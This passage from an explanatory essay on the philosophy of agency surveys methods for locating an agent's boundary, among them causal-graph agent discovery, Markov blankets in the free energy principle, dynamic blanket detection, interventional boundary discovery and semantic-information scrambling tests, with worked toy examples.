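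|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Choice, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
| Choice only | None | None |

Kenton and colleagues describe how the labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure gives that label to the variables the decision directly affects, and if it leaves out a utility, the label moves to that utility's direct causes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision aimed at a correct reading. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the correctness of the reading is left out. They argue that these answers don't conflict, because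 "the mechanism of the thermometer" means something different in each model.

Stability is a reason to prefer some of the mouse models over others. In the model with only choice and position, the mouse seems to want to be on the right. But if we move the cheese, the mouse's behaviour changes although nothing else in the model has. In the model with only position and cheese, changing the ice changes where the mouse ends up, for no reason that appears in the model.

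The model with all three variables and the model with only choice and cheese don't have this problem, since any change to the ice or the cheese shows up in a mechanism that the mouse responds to. They also have the same decision and utility. So in this example, the criteria for good variables remove the disagreement.

Stability depends on which changes we count. If the ice never changed, the model with position and cheese would be just as stable. The slipping would then be part of how the agent acts, much as a stick can be part of how a person pushes. The decision variable marks the outer edge of the agent, and that edge can move even when everyone agrees that the agent exists and wants cheese.

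Kenton expects an agent to remain present under a coarser choice of variables, but doesn't expect the number of agents or the labels to stay the same. He says he has no results on this. The first four rows of the table fit that expectation. In the last row, the procedure finds no agent because the model leaves out everything the mouse cares about. Abel and colleagues are therefore right that the agent disappears in some models, but this example shows only that we can miss an agent by leaving out too much. The thermostat is a better case for them, because a model can reasonably include or omit the design process.

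Kenton and colleagues also restrict which variables can be used. Much of their advice to modellers matches Woodward's criteria and has the same limits. Reversibly rewritten variables may satisfy it too. And if all we have is a video of the mouse, someone still has to construct the variable "choice" before the procedure can label it a decision.

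## Can an agent's boundary be learned from data?

The procedure that identified the mouse's decision needed someone to first supply variables such as "choice" and "position". Other methods search for the boundary in rawer data, such as the movements of many particles or a robot's sensor readings. Some use only observations of the system, while others use interventions.

### Screening off the inside

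Methods that only observe usually look for a Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting a given one. The idea extends to groups. If Z stands for the variables inside a thing and S for those outside, a blanket B satisfies

P(S, Z | B) = P(S | B) × P(Z | B).

Once we know B, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside.

In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause motion, and either motion or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "motion" is therefore the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, if we know the alarm rang, learning that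 there was no surge makes motion more likely.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role in his free energy principle, a general theory of how living things persist. In this theory, the blanket is the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. It consists of sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the organism acts.

However, most systems have many blankets. For the person with the stick, the hand is a blanket for the command, and the stick is a blanket for the command and the hand together. We can also treat the stick as a separate thing, with the hand and the object as its blanket. So we can't use the condition alone to decide whether the person ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick.

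### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses two ideas. The first, which they call a Pearl blanket after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, is the set of variables in a statistical model that we need to estimate another variable. The second, a Friston blanket, is supposed to be a physical boundary in the system itself. They compare the first to a contour line on a map and the second to a river.

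The main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a fluid and attract or repel one another over short distances, and a third of them can't exert any electrochemical force on the rest. Friston recorded which particles affected which and took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside. He then traced their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects to find their Markov blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane, which isn't surprising, since the forces were short-range. But he counted only electrochemical forces, although the particles also affected one another mechanically. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would also have changed the result.

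A blanket can also include things that clearly lie outside the organism. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer stimulates nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can stimulate the same cells. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the command's effect. Under Friston's rules, the hammer would then be one of the patient's sensory states.

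Adding the tendon and the sensory nerve to the model would remove the hammer from the blanket. But we could then add the chemicals at the last synapse and the ions at the last gate, and each addition would move the boundary inwards. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the location of a blanket depends partly on modelling choices, so finding one doesn't settle where an organism ends.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical construct, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to systems that change over time. Even if that is right about the mathematics, it doesn't tell us which of a system's many blankets is its physical boundary. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the distinction but places the two kinds of blanket on a continuum. It suggests adding features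 to the model that matter for the boundary in question, such as the way a cell produces its own membrane. This seems more promising, although the added features would then largely determine where the boundary is.

Timing is also a problem. Suppose a light is randomly on or off each second, and two machines, one inside a box and one outside, each copy what the light showed a second earlier. Neither machine affects the other, yet they always match, and the light's present state doesn't explain why. So the light isn't a blanket at any single moment, even though it is the only thing connecting the machines. If we know the light's whole history, knowing one machine's state adds no information about the other's. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption, common in early work on the free energy principle, that a lack of direct connections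 is enough to produce a statistical blanket.

### Detecting a blanket that moves

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define Markov blankets over histories for this reason. They accept that there are far too many blankets, so they prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their blankets can move, so a flame can count as a thing even though the burning material keeps changing.

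Their model describes the system coarsely, with a few numbers each for the outside (s), the boundary (b) and the inside (z). These change according to

next (s, b, z) = A × (s, b, z) + constant + noise,

where the matrix A has zeros wherever s would directly affect z or z would directly affect s. Every measured element, such as a particle, also has a label at each moment: outside, boundary or inside. Its measurements depend only on the coarse variables that match its label. An element can change labels, but it can't go straight from outside to inside without passing through the boundary.

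Neither the labels nor the coarse variables are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn, using a technique called variational Bayesian expectation maximisation:

1. Given the current estimate of the coarse variables, work out how probable each label is for every element at every moment.
2. Given those labels, estimate the coarse variables again.
3. Update the parameters, including A, and repeat.
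4. Run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

Beck and Ramstead tested their algorithm on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, whichever side the movement was on. Its second most common result made the stationary balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both are natural ways to see the toy, as the researchers had hoped, but they divide the same system differently.

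For a burning fuse, the best-scoring runs labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary in front of it and another behind. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, the researchers allowed up to 11 objects and the algorithm used five. These included a nucleus and a membrane, but each had two labels, one for its early form and one for its later one.

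The remaining test was the Lorenz attractor, a single point that moves chaotically around two regions of space. The algorithm labeled the point "object" near one region, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. Since there is only one point, the labels mark phases of its movement. So "object" in this method means a pattern that helps to simplify the description. A flame counts as an object, and the method doesn't check whether it adapts, as an agent would.

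Beck and Ramstead say that their labels have no special metaphysical significance. They also warn that the present version of their algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, partly because it treats the system's dynamics as linear. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies a version of the algorithm to a cup and its user, and notes that the calculations don't depend on the modeller's interpretation of the blanket as a physical surface.

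### Why observation can mislead

An agent's boundary has to do with what the agent affects, and observation alone can get this wrong. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show how with a construction that we can fill in with invented numbers. Suppose a robot moves more when there is more daylight. Let C be the daylight, with variance 1, and let the noise terms be independent and normally distributed:

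- the robot's action is a = C + noise of variance 1
- its wheel speed is s = a + noise of variance 4
- its light sensor reads d = C + noise of variance 0.1

For normally distributed variables, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. (The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) For the action and the wheel speed, ρ² = 4/(2 × 6) = 0.33, which gives 0.20 nats. For the action and the light sensor, ρ² = 1/(2 × 1.1) = 0.45, which gives 0.30 nats. So a method that ranks readings by their mutual information with the action puts the light sensor above the wheel speed, although the robot has no effect on daylight.

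More data wouldn't help, because these are the true values. But if we choose the action at random, with the same variance and regardless of the daylight, its information about the wheel speed stays at 0.20 nats and its information about the light sensor falls to zero.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a method called interventional boundary discovery. Its target is the agent's "sphere of influence", which contains every observed variable whose later distribution changes under some intervention on the agent's actions. The method has four steps:

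1. Record 80 runs of 200 time steps in which the agent follows a simple exploratory policy, and 80 more in which its actions are completely random.
2. For each observed variable, calculate how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each run.
3. Test whether these changes differ between the two sets of runs.
4. Correct for the number of tests, so that only about 5% of the selected variables should be false discoveries, and keep the variables that pass.

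The method was tested in 12 settings, made by adding between 6 and 100 irrelevant variables to what the agent observes in six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that are right with the share of the right variables it selects, was 0.95 out of 1. In 11 of the 12 settings, agents trained on the selected variables did about as well as agents given exactly the right variables. In one of those 11, a hopping task, this means little because both scored close to zero. The benefit was largest in a reaching task with 50 irrelevant variables, where agents scored 929 with the selected variables and 12 with all of them.

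Another experiment reproduced the daylight problem by adding a hidden influence on both the actions and 12 irrelevant variables. Selection by mutual information scored 0.92 without the hidden influence and 0.40 with it, while the interventional method scored 0.93 and 0.95. The interventional method also detected variables when the action accounted for only about 5% of their variation. These results are strong, but they come from simulations in which the researchers could override every action and knew the right answer.

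### Influence is not the same as the agent

The things an agent can influence may be very different from its own parts. The toy thermostat's target temperature is inside it, while the room is part of its environment. If we randomise its signal to the heater, the room's temperature responds and the target doesn't, so the sphere of influence includes the room but not the target. Randomising the command of the person with the stick affects the hand, the stick, the object and a bell that the object strikes.

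The method also needs to know which variables are the agent's actions before it can randomise them, so part of the boundary is already given. This is not a problem when training robots, because an engineer knows which variables are the motor commands, but it means the method can't find an unknown agent inside a larger system.

### Scrambling what a system knows about its surroundings

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing which variables are actions. The test starts with a candidate division into system and environment, breaks the correlation between the two, and checks whether the system persists as well as before. Rocks swapped between fields last just as long, and hurricanes moved to other warm seas are about as likely to survive the next hour. But birds that have hidden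 food can't find their stores if they are moved to random forests, and more of them die within a year.

The intervention doesn't change which birds or which forests there are, only which bird is in which forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by negative entropy, which is high if the system is reliably in a few states and low if it could be in any of a great many, as a decaying body could. The value of the system's information is the extra entropy that scrambling causes by the end of a chosen period:

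value = H(system after scrambling) − H(system without scrambling).

An agent's persistence may depend on only some of its information. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulations, food is in one of five places in a row and an agent in the middle knows which, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat food up to one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish among the middle three places. We can merge those places without harming the agent, much as causal feature learning merges causes that have the same effect. This leaves "far left", "near" and "far right", with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or about 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this remaining information semantic, because the agent's persistence depends on it.

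They suggest that we could find agents automatically by searching for the division that maximizes such a measure, but leave this to future work. A simple case suggests some difficulties. Suppose a bird knows which of two places holds food. If it finds the food, it ends up in one particular state. Otherwise it dies and is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 other states. After we scramble its knowledge, it finds the food half the time, so its entropy rises from 0 to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits.

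| Candidate system | Information about the rest of the world | Value of that information |
|---|---|---|
| The bird | 1 bit | 6 bits |
| The bird and both food places | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The bird and an unrelated pebble | 1 bit | 6 bits |
| Two birds that live separately | 2 bits | 12 bits |

The test correctly scores the bird above the bird plus its food places. But it gives the bird and the bird plus a pebble the same score, and it scores two unrelated birds above one. If we divide the value by the amount of information, one bird, two birds and the bird with its pebble all tie. Some preference for small systems might break the tie, as Beck and Ramstead needed a preference for simple descriptions.

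The measure of persistence is also a choice, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out. Entropy doesn't measure whether a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. Tying agency to survival also excludes some familiar cases, such as the thermostat. A thermostat connected to the wrong room stops controlling the temperature but lasts just as long.

### Measuring exchange across a chosen boundary

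LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as parts of the experiment's specification. Their framework measures what crosses the specified boundary but doesn't search for it.

Their main experiments use a ring of 210 cells, each 0 or 1, which update by fixed rules that depend on their neighbours. Ten cells represent the agent and follow one rule, and the other 200 represent the environment and follow another. The researchers flip one cell and compare the next 32 steps with those of an unflipped copy. They measure how far flips inside spread outwards, how far flips outside spread inwards, and how well the inside retains a flip when they prevent the environment from responding to it.

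LuValle and colleagues summarise the balance as (outward − inward)/(outward + inward), which is positive if the agent affects the environment more than the environment affects the agent. For one pair of rules, the balance was −0.44 with six cells in the agent and +0.12 with twenty. They acknowledge that some of this difference may not be due to the boundary itself, because widening the agent also changes which rule the added cells follow. They suggest that future work check whether a result holds across all plausible boundaries.

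High scores don't distinguish agents from other systems either. LuValle and colleagues tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of rules, and 1,625 of them showed both exchange across the boundary and some retention inside it, although none had been given a task.

A certain kind of regulation provably needs information. Suppose a controller has to match an unpredictable yes-or-no signal, and the signal can affect the result only through the controller's sensor, memory and action. If the controller is wrong 10% of the time, every link must carry at least 0.53 bits. But information isn't enough for good regulation. In one comparison, two controllers were identical except that one always did the opposite of the other. They had exactly the same information scores, but one succeeded 78.8% of the time and the other 21.2%. Similarly, a thermostat that heats the room when it's already hot may exchange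 as much information with the room as one that works.

### Choices that no method makes

| Method | What someone has to supply | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic blanket detection | Measurements, a limit on the number of objects, how many numbers describe each | A changing division into inside, boundary and outside |
| Interventional boundary discovery | The agent's actions, the observed variables, the time lags | The variables that the actions affect |
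| Scrambling test | A candidate division, a period, the starting conditions, a measure of persistence | How much the system's persistence depends on its information |
| Perturbational framework | The boundary, the scale, the time horizon, the cells to flip | How much influence crosses the boundary |

All of these methods take their base variables as given. If the robot's sensors reported s + d and s − d instead of the wheel speed s and the daylight d, both readings would respond to the action, so interventional boundary discovery would keep both. It could not exclude the daylight, because the daylight would no longer be a separate variable.

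The scale can be partly learned, because Beck and Ramstead's algorithm builds its own macrovariables. But the algorithm can't find a boundary inside a particle if the data describe whole particles. For the cell simulation, the researchers also chose settings that favour compact objects, which made it easier to find a nucleus and a membrane.

The answer can depend entirely on the time horizon. Over an hour, a bird in the wrong forest won't starve, so the scrambling test would give it about the same score as a rock. Over a century, all the birds die whether or not they know where their food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the period that gives the largest value, which would presumably fall in between. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but we would still have to decide which measure to maximise.

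The result depends on which interventions are available. If the brain's command is randomised, the hand, the stick and the object all respond, which puts them in the person's sphere of influence. Someone who can only move the stick at random, with the hand off it, will see only the object respond.
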